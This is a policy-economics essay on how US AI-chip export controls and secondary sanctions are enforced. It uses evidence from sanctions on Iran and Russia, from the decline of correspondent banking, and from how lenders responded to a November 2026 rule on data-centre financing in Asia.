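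In December 2025 Nvidia was preparing software that estimates a chip's location partly from such delays, beginning with its Blackwell generation. Data-centre operators would choose whether to install it. A smuggler would decline, but if suppliers or lenders made installation a condition of business, refusal would be a warning sign. Nvidia has a commercial reason for caution, because Chinese regulators summoned it in July 2025 over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them.

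Even a perfect location check would miss remote access. If engineers in Hangzhou rent a server in Johor through a front company, the chip is still at its declared location. Location checks would be most useful against resellers who ship servers on to China, but would do almost nothing to help a cloud provider identify its tenants.

### Why a fairly good check may go unused

Suppose a cloud provider has 1,000 customers, 20 of which are fronts, and uses a check that catches 80 percent of fronts but wrongly flags 10 percent of honest customers. The check catches 16 fronts and misses four. It also flags 98 of the 980 honest customers, so only 16 of the 114 flagged customers, or 14 percent, are fronts.

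The provider must now decide how to treat 114 customers, most of them innocent. If each brings in $50,000 of profit a year, refusing them all means giving up $5.7 million, of which $4.9 million comes from honest firms. A full investigation would let the provider keep the honest firms, but at $60,000 per customer it would cost $6.84 million, more than the profit it would save. The provider would do better to refuse everyone on the list, much as some banks drop whole classes of customers. Investigating is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $43,000 per customer.

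The provider could instead drop the check. It would then keep the $5.7 million and serve 16 more fronts, which is more profitable if expected fines and lost supply come to less than about $356,000 per front. Keeping the check but ignoring its results carries the most legal risk, because the provider's own files would show that it had noticed something wrong. A law that punishes firms for what they know can therefore lead them to refuse too many customers or check too few.

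Much depends on how common fronts are, which nobody knows. With the same check:

| Fronts among 1,000 customers | Fronts flagged | Honest firms flagged | Share of flagged customers that are fronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14 percent |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47 percent |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67 percent |

A provider can raise the share of flagged customers that are fronts by checking only groups in which fronts are more common, such as new companies that want hundreds of servers. It can also check the 114 flagged customers again. If the second check is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, about 23 customers will still be flagged, of whom 13 are fronts. Real checks are rarely this independent, because a front with well-forged papers will pass every check that relies on papers.

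### Whether firms choose not to know

Critics of this view object that intermediaries often choose to remain ignorant. A seller can ask for an installation address in one email, and a seller in Singapore can drive to Johor and back in a day. Even a $60,000 investigation would cost only 0.3 percent of the price of a $20 million order. A firm that skips these checks most likely doesn't want to know what they would find.

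Legal risk gives firms a motive not to find out who owns their customers. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese companies remotely were lawful. A provider that carefully recorded its tenants' parent companies now has a file that investigators could use against it, while a competitor that asked fewer questions does not.

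The usual reply is that small firms cannot trace ownership across several countries. For example, a reseller in Kuala Lumpur with five employees might have a Singaporean customer owned by a British Virgin Islands company. The reseller can find the owner's name in the Singaporean register for a few dollars. But the public cannot look up the shareholders of a British Virgin Islands company, so the reseller has to ask the customer and cannot easily check the answer. A bank or a large server maker could hire investigators in each country, but the reseller's whole profit on an order of two servers might not cover their fee.

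This reply is convincing for small orders but weak for the large ones that matter most to the controls. It also isn't much of a legal defence, because BIS treats being unable to locate the customer's ultimate parent as a warning sign in itself. Even a small reseller that has made an honest effort is supposed to turn the customer away or involve BIS if it cannot resolve the doubt. Shared checks would help. Nvidia's list of approved buyers, for example, saves a distributor from investigating each buyer again.

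One way to tell real ignorance from deliberate ignorance is to watch what firms do once the information is public. After BIS puts a company on the Entity List, anyone can easily look it up. An operator that had been fooled should drop that customer and closely check any new one with the same directors, address or source of payment. If it rents the same machines to such a company a month later, a lack of information is no longer a good explanation.

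## What secondary sanctions show about the threat of losing access

The punishment and dependence views predict different conduct mainly for firms that American courts cannot reach but that still need something the United States can withhold. The chip controls are too recent to show which prediction is right, but the United States has for much longer threatened to cut foreign banks and companies off from dollars and American customers, mainly over trade with Iran and Russia.

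### The BNP Paribas penalty

The penalty that most frightened foreign banks was for breaking ordinary American law, not a secondary sanction. In June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to plead guilty to moving more than $8.8 billion for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban parties under US sanctions. American law applied because the payments passed through the US financial system. The U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion* describes how the bank removed the names of sanctioned parties from payment messages and used other banks to hide its own role. It continued after its own lawyers told it this was illegal.

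BNP agreed to pay $8.97 billion, slightly more than the value of the illegal payments. Banks earn only a small fee on a payment. If BNP had earned 1 percent on these, it would have gained about $88 million. By Becker's reasoning, the business was then worth doing only if the chance of such a penalty was below 1 percent. Other banks had reason to raise their estimate of that chance, because the Manhattan district attorney had resolved seven major sanctions cases against large international banks since 2009.

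In addition to the fine, New York's financial regulator required BNP to part with 13 employees, including the group's chief operating officer, and to suspend dollar clearing for a year in the business lines most involved. Dollar clearing is the settlement of dollar payments through banks in the United States. A full suspension would probably have done more damage than the fine, because an international bank that can't settle dollar payments can't finance much commodity trade or serve most multinational companies.

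The BNP case made later threats easier to believe, but it doesn't show that threats work on firms prosecutors can't reach, because BNP had a New York branch.

### Why European companies left Iran

The secondary sanctions that the United States reimposed in 2018 were a better test, because European governments opposed them and wanted trade with Iran to continue. Companies still left Iran. According to the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2025), they could not risk losing access to the dollar and the American financial system, even though the EU was still a party to the nuclear agreement.

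The French oil company Total was unusually frank about why it complied with US secondary sanctions on Iran. It had spent less than €40 million on a large Iranian gas project, while American banks took part in more than 90 percent of the company's financing and American shareholders owned over 30 percent of it. The EU's imports from Iran fell from about €10 billion in 2017 to €0.7 billion in 2019, and its exports to Iran more than halved.

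France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a payment channel for trade with Iran, in early 2019. It was meant to match what European exporters were owed with what European importers owed, so that no money had to cross the Iranian border. It completed one known transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023. INSTEX provided a way to pay for shipments, but it would not have compensated an exporter for losing its American customers.

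### Why the EU's blocking statute did not hold them

The EU's 1996 blocking law bars EU companies from complying with certain American laws, and in 2018 the EU added the reimposed Iran sanctions to the list. A company may ask the European Commission for permission to comply if disobeying the United States would cause serious harm.

Telekom Deutschland cancelled the telephone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Germany, early and without giving reasons. Telekom's parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States. Bank Melli challenged the cancellation under the statute, and a Hamburg court referred the dispute to the EU's highest court. *The prohibition imposed by EU law on complying with secondary sanctions* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2021) summarises the ruling.

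The court held that the ban applies even if no American official has ordered the company to do anything. A company may still end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that it did so to obey the American sanctions, the company has to prove otherwise, and if it can't, a national court may annul the cancellation. The annulment must not cause the company disproportionate economic loss. To judge this, the national court should weigh how likely and how large the loss would be, and whether the company had asked the Commission for permission.

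The last condition weakens the statute where American pressure is strongest. A company that earns half its money in the United States has a better argument that the loss would be disproportionate than one that earns nothing there. Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20*, a law firm's summary, reports the Hamburg court's view that the Commission grants permission rather restrictively and that a mere risk of economic loss is not enough to get it.

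The penalties for disobeying the EU were also small. In Principle's *US secondary sanctions* reports that only a few member states have set any, and that the German maximum is €500,000. Deutsche Telekom's sales in 2021 were more than €100 billion. If half of that was at stake in America, a one-in-100,000 chance of losing a year's American sales would cost the group as much in expected revenue as the maximum German fine. Most large firms followed Washington even though their home government had taken the other side. This counts against the home-government view, although the EU had never made disobedience expensive.

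### Bank Kunlun and other firms with little to lose

China handled the same problem by leaving payments for Iranian oil to a bank that could bear the risk. Bank of Kunlun is a small lender controlled by the state oil company CNPC. In July 2012 the US Treasury cut it off from the American banking system for serving sanctioned Iranian banks. Kunlun had little dollar business to lose, and it remained the main channel for Chinese payments for Iranian oil. China's largest banks could therefore avoid those payments without cutting off the country's refineries. The US also had much less left to threaten Kunlun with, because it could not cut the bank off twice.

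But Kunlun could not entirely ignore the United States. In late 2018 it told customers that it would stop taking Iranian payments, and it later resumed only for trade that the sanctions allowed. This was probably because its owner, CNPC, operates around the world and has a great deal to lose. Using a subsidiary to take risks protects a parent company only if the American authorities don't blame the parent.

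Much of the oil trade then moved to companies with even fewer foreign ties, especially independent refineries in China's Shandong province, which pay in yuan and buy through obscure traders. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018 to well below 1 million in 2019. By 2024 they had recovered to roughly 1.5 million, nearly all of which went to China.

KSE cites the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline from Russia to Germany as another case in which the threat of secondary sanctions affected European businesses immediately. Allseas, the Swiss-based company laying the pipe and the most capable contractor for the job, stopped work in December 2019 because of the threat. This delayed the pipeline by well over a year, but Russian-controlled ships finished it in September 2021.

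### Russian trade before the threat to banks

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their allies banned exports of many goods to Russia and cut major Russian banks off from SWIFT. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, used Russian customs records to measure the direct effect of the export bans and found that imports of a product from a country that had banned its export fell by 55 percent. But Russian buyers could often get the same product, or a substitute, elsewhere.

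*The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) examined whether sanctioned goods were reaching Russia through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which share a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into it with few checks. The study compared European exports of sanctioned and other goods to Russia, these three countries and the rest of the world, before and after the sanctions. Sanctioned exports to the three countries rose by 30 percent more than exports of other goods. Some of these shipments may never have arrived, because they could be diverted while crossing Russia.

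The extra trade with the three neighbours offset only about 10 percent of the fall in direct exports to Russia, though it replaced a large share of the lost trade in more than 200 product categories. Other routes were larger. *Decision to leave*, a trademark study by the same economists and Peeva, found that industrial and military-relevant goods under trademarks from neutral countries offset 23 to 39 percent of the drop in Western trade. Intermediaries in neutral countries that sold Western brands offset another 20 percent. The new routes appeared within months, and many of the importers were new to the trade.

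*The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia* (Funke and Wende, 2025) finds that increased exports to Russia from China, Turkey, Kazakhstan, India and Brazil offset about 45 percent of the decline in its imports of a broad group of technology products. For 50 products that Western governments consider most important to Russian weapons, known as *common high-priority goods*, the increase offset nearly 70 percent. Buyers seem willing to pay more to replace products that matter more to their country's army.

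In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early studied American sanctions since 1950 and found that the countries whose trade undermined them were often American allies. Their firms could profit by selling to the sanctioned countries, and their governments could expect the United States to hesitate before punishing an ally. Dubai's trade with Iran is one of Early's main cases. Singapore and the Emirates have similar protection today, as commercial hubs on good terms with the United States.

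### Executive Order 14114

By the end of 2023, most of the military inputs that Russia still imported came through intermediaries in third countries, according to the International Working Group on Russian Sanctions (2024). The US government could not easily find thousands of trading companies, but most of them needed a bank. On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which threatened the banks with secondary sanctions.

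Suppose a Chinese company sells machine tools to a Russian arms factory, which pays in yuan through a bank in Zhejiang province. The deal involves no dollars and no Americans. Under the order, the Treasury can punish the bank after answering three questions:

1. Is it a foreign financial institution? The Zhejiang bank is.
2. Was the transaction significant? The Treasury considers such things as its size, how often the bank made similar ones and whether the bank tried to hide it.
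3. Did the transaction have a forbidden link to Russia? It is enough that the bank acted for a party under sanctions for working in certain sectors, such as defence or technology, or that the payment involved Russia's military-industrial base.

The Treasury does not have to show that the bank took part knowingly. Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024), a law firm's note, describes the order as covering banks that took part "knowingly or unknowingly". A bank therefore can't defend itself by showing that it believed the Chinese company's invoice, though a chip reseller sometimes can under the EAR.

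The Treasury can then impose one of two penalties, according to Protiviti's *Ten Things Foreign Financial Institutions Should Know About Executive Order 14114*. It can forbid American banks to provide the foreign bank with *correspondent accounts*, which foreign banks use to make dollar payments, or it can block the foreign bank's property and bar Americans from dealing with it at all. It can impose either penalty without a trial, even if the bank has no presence in the United States.

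In June 2024 the Treasury widened the order by expanding the definition of "Russia's military-industrial base" to include everyone sanctioned under the main Russia order, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Expands Secondary Sanctions Targeting FFIs Transacting With Sanctioned Russian Persons*. After the change, foreign banks risked secondary sanctions for dealing with roughly 4,500 parties, including Russia's largest banks, up from about 1,200.

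### What the banks did

Chinese banks reacted within weeks. In February 2024, Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, a regional lender that many Russian importers used, told customers it was ending its Russian business. Several large state banks stopped accepting payments from sanctioned Russian banks. That summer, a payments executive told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Chinese banks were sending back about 80 percent of payments in yuan. The figure may be too high, because the executive's company sold workarounds.

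Turkish banks delayed or refused payments and closed Russian companies' accounts. In the Emirates, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Dubai Islamic Bank suspended several accounts linked to trade in Russian goods, Reuters reported in March 2024. Kyrgyzstan's card-processing centre stopped serving Russian Mir cards in April, though the immediate reason was a separate American sanction on the company that runs Mir.

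These reactions are the best evidence that the threat of losing access can work without prosecution. Regional Chinese banks had little reason to fear prosecution in the United States, but they wanted to protect their other customers' dollar payments. The switch to yuan had not removed that risk. *Trading around Geopolitics* (Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik, 2024) reports that more than 80 percent of Russia's imports from China were already priced in yuan by the end of 2023. The banks also acted against the stated policy of the Chinese government, which rejects American secondary sanctions, though officials in Beijing may have quietly approved.

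The effect on trade was sharp but much of it was temporary:

| Flow | 2023 | Early 2024 | Full year 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese exports to Russia | About $111 billion | March down about 16 percent on a year earlier | About $115 billion |
| Chinese exports of high-priority goods to Russia | More than $600 million in December | Slightly over $300 million in March | – |
| Turkish exports to Russia | About $11 billion | Down by about a third on a year earlier | Less than $9 billion |
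| All Russian goods imports | About $285 billion | – | About $283 billion |

The fall in high-priority goods probably overstates the effect of the order, because December was a peak and trade usually slows around the Chinese New Year. Russia's total imports barely fell over the year. Turkey's exports did not recover in the same way. Turkish banks and manufacturers do far more business with Europe and the United States than a small bank on the Chinese–Russian border.

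Russian importers found other ways to pay, including small regional banks in China, the Shanghai branch of the Russian state bank VTB, and agents in third countries who charged commissions of several percent. Some bartered or used cryptocurrency. About 200 smaller Russian banks were still connected to SWIFT in 2025, according to the Free Russia Foundation (2025), an advocacy group that considers them a channel for evasion. The order had made trade slower and more expensive. That may be enough to discourage sellers of ordinary goods with thin margins, but not sellers of AI servers. At the prices reported in October 2026, a set of Nvidia chips cost $2.2 million more in China than elsewhere, and a 5 percent commission on the Chinese price would be only $140,000.

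### Punishing the banks that stayed

For more than a year the Treasury relied on the threat alone. It first used the new power against a bank in January 2025, when it sanctioned Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan, which it accused of helping the Russian defence bank Promsvyazbank move money. In July the EU listed two small Chinese banks near the Russian border. None of the three was an important international bank and, as with Kunlun, the business had ended up at banks with the least to lose from sanctions.

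The United States has also sanctioned providers of new payment methods. In August 2025 it targeted the Kyrgyz company that issues A7A5, a digital token backed by roubles on deposit at Promsvyazbank. Such a token lets a buyer in Moscow pay a supplier abroad without going through an international bank.

According to JD Supra's *OFAC Designates Rosneft and Lukoil in Significant Expansion of Sanctions*, the Treasury imposed sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies in October 2025 and repeated its warning to foreign banks. Reliance, an Indian refiner with large international businesses, stopped importing Russian crude for its export refinery in November. Nayara, another Indian refiner, is partly owned by Rosneft and was already under EU sanctions, and it kept buying Russian crude. Reliance also had to prepare for a European ban on fuel made from Russian oil, so American pressure was only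 part of its motive.

Chinese exports to Russia fell to about $103 billion in 2025, a tenth less than the year before. The banks explain at most part of that drop, because Russia had also sharply raised a fee on imported cars, and Chinese car sales there collapsed.

### Which firms held back

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *To Comply or Not to Comply*, studied records of individual shipments from India, Mexico, Pakistan and Vietnam, none of which joined the sanctions on Russia. They compared exports of sanctioned and other products before and after the invasion of Ukraine. Local subsidiaries of companies from sanctioning countries cut their exports of sanctioned products to Russia by 34 percent relative to other products, while domestic firms raised theirs by 36 percent.

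The domestic firms that sold more to sanctioning countries sent fewer sanctioned goods to Russia, while those that bought more from sanctioning countries sent more. The second finding is some evidence against the view that dependence on American supply makes firms comply, because chip resellers also buy from the United States and sell elsewhere.

Li and colleagues think the threat to these importers was weak, since BIS was slow to add names to the Entity List and a firm could buy through a proxy. Another possible reason is that a company that already imports Western goods has something to divert, so it has more to gain from breaking the rules as well as more to lose. The study estimates that rerouting accounted for 69 percent of the growth in domestic firms' sanctioned exports. That is closer to a maximum than a best guess, because the method counts as rerouted any product that domestic firms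 both imported from sanctioning countries and exported to Russia in the same quarter.

When Turkish affiliates of Western multinationals held back from selling to Russia, firms without Western owners took over. *Trading around Geopolitics* (Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik, 2026) uses Turkish customs data to compare Turkey's exports to Russia with its exports to the rest of the world from 2021 to 2023, excluding re-exported foreign goods. Exports to Russia rose by about 33 percent relative to exports elsewhere. More than 8,000 firms without Western owners began selling there, adding about $2.8 billion a year. The Western affiliates gave up an estimated $230 million a year in sales, as if they had faced a tariff of up to 42 percent.

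The affiliates also held back on products that were not under sanctions, which suggests that their parents worried about reputation as well as the law. Western ownership seems to have mattered more than Western customers. In the 2024 version of the study, which covered a shorter period, the share of a firm's exports that went to the United States had no clear effect once ownership was taken into account. This differs from what Li and colleagues found for sales to sanctioning countries.

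A Western parent can be prosecuted at home, so its subsidiary's caution is partly a response to ordinary punishment. Evidence from Germany also suggests that ordinary punishment matters. *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2018) uses central bank records covering eleven episodes of EU and UN sanctions between 2002 and 2015. Banks in Germany cut their loans and other holdings in the sanctioned countries by 38 percent relative to other countries, but their branches and subsidiaries abroad made no significant cut on average.

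Affiliates in countries that did not belong to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, increased their positions in sanctioned countries by 66 percent, though they held only 2.6 percent of all foreign affiliates' positions there. In the published version, Efing, Goldbach and colleagues (2023) found that affiliates increased lending even from some countries that had imposed the same sanctions as Germany, if those countries had weak institutions and anti-crime policies. The data do not identify the borrowers, so much of this lending may have been lawful. A group that wants to keep risky customers may still prefer to serve them from a country with weak oversight.

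| Study | Firms and period | Who held back | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Exporters in four neutral countries, 2021–2023 | Western-owned firms; firms that sold to sanctioning countries | Domestic firms, especially importers of Western goods |
| Corsetti and colleagues | Turkish exporters, 2021–2023 | Affiliates of Western multinationals | Turkish firms, including thousands of new exporters |
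| Efing and colleagues | German banks and their affiliates, 2002–2015 | Banks in Germany | Affiliates in places with weak enforcement |

None of these studies measures the effect of Executive Order 14114, because their data end before it or within days of it. Funke and Wende instead simulated stronger secondary sanctions in a model of world trade. They compared raising costs equally for all re-exported goods with raising them most for advanced goods, at the same average cost to re-exporters. The uniform version mainly drove out the least efficient traders. The targeted version raised the price of advanced goods and reduced Russia's imports of them further. This result supports concentrating on a few valuable products, as the chip controls do, but the simulation doesn't test whether officials would find the right traders.

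### How far the lesson carries to chips

Banks are unusually easy to threaten because they need dollars every day. Suppose a bank earns $5 million a year from Russian payments and $500 million from other business that depends on dollars. It should drop the Russian payments if keeping them adds more than a 1 percent chance of losing the other business.

A data-centre operator has more time before a cutoff reduces its profit. The operator in the earlier examples stood to lose $25 million a year, worth $250 million today. If its present servers kept earning for four years after Nvidia cut it off, the loss would begin only in the fifth year and would be worth about $171 million today. The chance of being cut off would then have to exceed 12 percent, rather than 8, to make a $20 million illegal deal unattractive.

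| Firm | What it needs | When the loss begins | Break-even chance of losing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Dollar payments | At once | 1 percent |
| Data-centre operator | New chips, parts and software support | After four years in this example | 12 percent |
| Reseller created for one order | One delivery | Never | Never reached |

Four years may be an overestimate, because an operator could lose software support or its lenders' confidence much sooner. If Washington threatened the lenders, as it did over Russia, the operators that borrow from them would adopt some of the banks' caution.

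The threat can also disrupt trade with Russia more than it can disrupt the use of smuggled chips. Each shipment to Russia needs a new payment, so deliveries stop when a bank becomes too worried to process them. A smuggled server that has reached Shenzhen can run for years, whatever happens to the reseller. Rented computing is more like banking, because a Chinese tenant in Johor needs the operator's service every day and the operator can end it. Experience with banks is therefore a fairly good guide to what large cloud providers will do under the November rule, but a poor guide to smuggling.

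Chips are in one respect easier to control than the goods that Russia imports. A trader in Kazakhstan can buy bearings or machine tools from many manufacturers, whereas almost everyone who wants Nvidia's chips has to get them from Nvidia's own network. New firms can appear as quickly as they did in Turkey, but Nvidia and the server makers can refuse to supply firms with no track record, so newcomers may have to rely on established buyers for chips.

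Firm-level shipping records would help show how much the threat of losing supply matters. Researchers could split the growth in suspicious server exports between existing companies and new ones, as Corsetti and colleagues did for Turkey. If the threat works, established companies should withdraw and newcomers should account for a growing share of these exports.

Nvidia's 2026 list of approved buyers offers another comparison. Companies left off the list lost much of the future business that gave them a reason to obey the export controls. If that business had been restraining them, they should since have become more willing than similar companies on the list to resell servers to China or accept large Chinese tenants. But Nvidia may have excluded them because they were already doing this, so researchers would need to know how each company behaved before and after the list was introduced.

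The most informative cases would be operators that have no American assets, have full data centres and don't plan to buy more chips. They have little to fear from a US court or from Nvidia refusing to sell to them. If they drop large Chinese tenants as readily as operators that are still expanding do, their lenders or their own governments are probably the reason.

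## Whether pressure brings careful screening or blanket refusal

Under the threat of secondary sanctions, Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank ended its Russian business instead of sorting lawful payments from unlawful ones. Under the November 2026 rule, data-centre operators and the banks that lend to them have a similar choice between investigating each Chinese tenant and turning them all away.

*Treasury calls for response to de-risking* (2023), a notice from ICBA, an association of American community banks, defines the Treasury's term *de-risking* as ending or restricting relationships "indiscriminately with broad categories of customers" instead of managing each customer's risk. Refusing lawful business in this way is also overcompliance. It can make a control stronger than its text, because a bank that refuses every company of a certain kind also refuses front companies that would pass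 a check, though honest companies of that kind lose the service too.

### How correspondent banking shrank

The best evidence on which response to expect comes from correspondent banking. Suppose a winemaker in Moldova sells to an importer in Chicago for dollars. The winemaker's bank has no direct access to the American payment system, so it receives the dollars through an account it keeps at a bank in New York.

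The New York bank knows the Moldovan bank but has never met the winemaker. It earns a small fee for handling a payment, but could face a penalty like BNP Paribas's if the payment turned out to belong to a party under sanctions. Banks were also unsure how far regulators expected them to look into their customers' customers.

Suppose the Moldovan account earns the New York bank $60,000 a year, and reviewing it costs $30,000. If regulators become stricter and the review now costs $70,000, the bank loses $10,000 a year on the account and will close it, even if the Moldovans are honest. An account that earns $2 million would still easily cover the higher cost. Higher liability can therefore lead banks to drop small customers even if they are no riskier than large ones.

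Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020) measured the decline in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, written for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. Using SWIFT data, they found that the number of active correspondents had fallen by about 20 percent since 2011. Almost every country lost some, and Latin America lost the most, according to Central Banking's *BIS research finds 20% drop in active correspondent banks*. A later BIS update, *Correspondent banking trends persisted in 2020, even as payment landscape changed*, counts relationships between banks, which had fallen by about 25 percent by 2020. More recent BIS charts show the worldwide retreat continuing to 2022.

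### How far liability was to blame

Countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money lost more correspondent banking relationships, as one would expect if banks feared penalties. But Rice and colleagues also found that trade and economic growth helped countries keep them, which suggests that commercial reasons also mattered. In 2020 the number of relationships fell by 4 percent, while the volume of cross-border payments rose by 2 percent and their value by 7 percent. At least part of the decline looks like normal consolidation, with banks sending more money through fewer accounts.

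The Treasury Department reached a similar conclusion in its 2023 strategy on de-risking. According to its fact sheet, profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions, but compliance costs affected profitability. The customers that had the most trouble keeping accounts were small and medium-sized money-transfer firms, charities working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that sent few payments through their correspondents. Two of these three groups are small customers by definition, which fits the arithmetic above.

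Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation*, a commentary by lawyers, is among the criticisms of the Treasury's explanation. The explanation does leave open the hardest question, whether legal risk caused the closures, because an account closed for lack of profit may have been profitable until that risk rose. The same commentary points out that no bank has faced enforcement for filing too many suspicious activity reports. BIS doesn't fine cloud providers for rejecting lawful tenants either, so a provider that considers only legal risk will tend to reject too many.

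Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Relationships*, come closest to isolating the effect of lost accounts. They combined confidential records of ended correspondent relationships with export data for individual firms in emerging Europe to see what happened to a firm when its bank lost its correspondent. Their policy brief, *How the Withdrawal of Global Correspondent Banks Hurts Emerging Europe*, relies on an unexpected change by the American regulator that was unrelated to any particular exporter's prospects. A simple comparison might mislead, because a correspondent may leave a country whose exports are already falling.

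Exports fell substantially at the affected firms, especially small and medium-sized ones. According to the version forthcoming in a journal, firms made up only part of the loss by selling more at home, so their total revenue and employment fell, and some closed. Total exports within product categories also fell in the countries that lost more correspondent banks. Rival exporters in those countries evidently did not pick up all the lost trade, and many firms could not simply move to another bank. If refused cloud tenants have as much trouble finding another provider, blanket refusal would considerably reduce computing use by both lawful and unlawful users.

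### Lenders were cautious before the rule

Banks that finance Asian data centres had started to refuse lawful business about a year before the November rule. The Star's *Bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips* (2026), a Bloomberg report from January, describes private worries among at least nine bankers at global lenders. Chinese companies could then lawfully rent Nvidia chips outside China, but a Western bank had declined to finance a Malaysian operator late in 2025 because of a link to China, which is a clear case of overcompliance.

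The same worries were slowing a loan of about $300 million to PaleBlueDot, a Californian company that planned to serve the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu from Tokyo. By September 2026 PaleBlueDot was seeking about $600 million from private credit investors for a site in South Korea, meant for the same client. Cautious banks may have pushed the company towards other lenders, but the two projects are separate, so the change of lender doesn't prove it.

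Other decisions in this period were more selective, or not cautious at all. In 2025 JPMorgan and Citigroup each committed about $120 million to a $2.8 billion loan for Bridge Data Centres, an operator owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital. Bridge's customers in Malaysia included Megaspeed and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Campbell's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks* treats the loan as a failure to spot a problem customer. In February 2026 Bridge told its lenders that it had replaced Megaspeed, which had reserved 68.4 megawatts, with Zenlayer, a cloud company from Los Angeles (Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer*, 2026). Bridge dropped one customer under suspicion, not its Chinese customers in general. As late as October, banks were becoming more comfortable with loans for AI chips, according to The Business Times'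 *Banks chase risky chip loans in Asia’s US$8.2 trillion AI buildout* (2026).

That changed in the second week of November, when press reports about Megaspeed made new American restrictions likely. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that bank executives estimated about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. One executive at a local investment bank said that once the United States opens an investigation into a company, "no lender will touch you". This was on 13 November, three days before BIS released its rule.

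### What lenders did after 16 November

Within two days, the rule stopped work on a $480 million loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean company that wanted to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance to use in Malaysia. Bankers at five lenders discussed pulling out or not joining for fear of violating the restrictions, according to The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026). Aolani said it was working with regulators and lenders so the project could go ahead "in full compliance with the new ruling".

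The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) lists three more troubled deals. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report from early December, adds a large one in Indonesia.

| Borrower | Loan | Site and Chinese customer | Lenders' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | Up to $6.6 billion | Partly Malaysia; ByteDance among the customers | Delay while banks seek stricter compliance terms |
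| Zankore | Up to $3.1 billion | Indonesia; none named | Questions about licences; Zankore has drawn no money |
| Aolani Cloud | $480 million | Malaysia; ByteDance | Work frozen |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Malaysia; Alibaba | At least one bank declined; others are reviewing |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Thailand; Tencent | A private credit fund stepped back |

Excluding Zankore, these loans total about $7.8 billion. Nobody had reported a cancellation by 29 November (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*).

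Most of these refusals aren't overcompliance. Even at $50,000 a chip, $480 million would buy 9,600 chips, nearly thirty times the 333 B200s that a data centre may provide to Chinese companies without a licence. A bank that refuses to fund such a purchase until BIS has licensed it is doing roughly what the rule requires. The clearest refusals came from one bank and one fund, both over projects for very large Chinese companies.

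Lenders also have a reason to wait apart from fear of BIS. Suppose a bank lends $100 million for four years and expects a $10 million profit. If BIS refuses the licence, the tenant leaves and the bank loses $40 million. The loan is worth making only if the chance of refusal is below 10/(10 + 40), or 20 percent. BIS decides case by case and has hardly begun doing so, so a banker can't say with any confidence whether the chance is 5 percent or 50.

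The bank can avoid most of this risk by waiting for the licence. Manoj Purush, a Singapore lawyer at the firm Reed Smith, told Reuters that lenders may ask borrowers to show the licence before they draw money to buy chips. Operators may also ask customers to identify who will use the computing power and to report changes of ownership. A New York bank could not protect itself this way when dealing with the Moldovan bank, because no agency would certify in advance that the Moldovan bank's customers were lawful. This difference is a good reason to expect less blanket refusal of large AI projects than of small foreign banks.

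A small lawful tenant is in a weaker position. A Chinese start-up that rents 200 H100s in Japan needs no licence under the remote-access rule, so it has no licence to show a nervous lender or operator.

American banks seem to have moved first. Citigroup and JPMorgan had already added terms to the proposed Bridge loan that make the borrower responsible for following US chip rules and could let the banks declare a default if it breaks them. Dina (2026), in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*, relays a Bloomberg report that the banks' head offices in New York decided this before the most damaging news about Megaspeed broke. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said their firms had not changed their terms, because American banks faced the greater risk, which fits the view that fear of punishment determines how firms respond.

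Within a week, however, Citigroup, Standard Chartered and the three big Singaporean banks (DBS, OCBC and UOB) wanted clients to disclose who used their chips and to prove that they followed the new rules, according to CFi.CN's *AI芯片管制收紧 银行严审数据中心最终用户* (2026), a Chinese financial news summary. The Business Times' *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres* (2026) reports that Malaysia's Maybank was reviewing its portfolio too. OCBC said it had asked its clients and found no major problem, since most of its data-centre business served very large American cloud companies. These are examples of screening, though a bank that screens existing borrowers may still avoid new ones.

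The Singaporean banks can be selective about data centre loans. These make up only about 3 to 5 percent of their total lending, according to a credit analysis cited in *US chip restrictions could slow AI financing* (Tan, 2026).

### Prices, loan totals and forecasts

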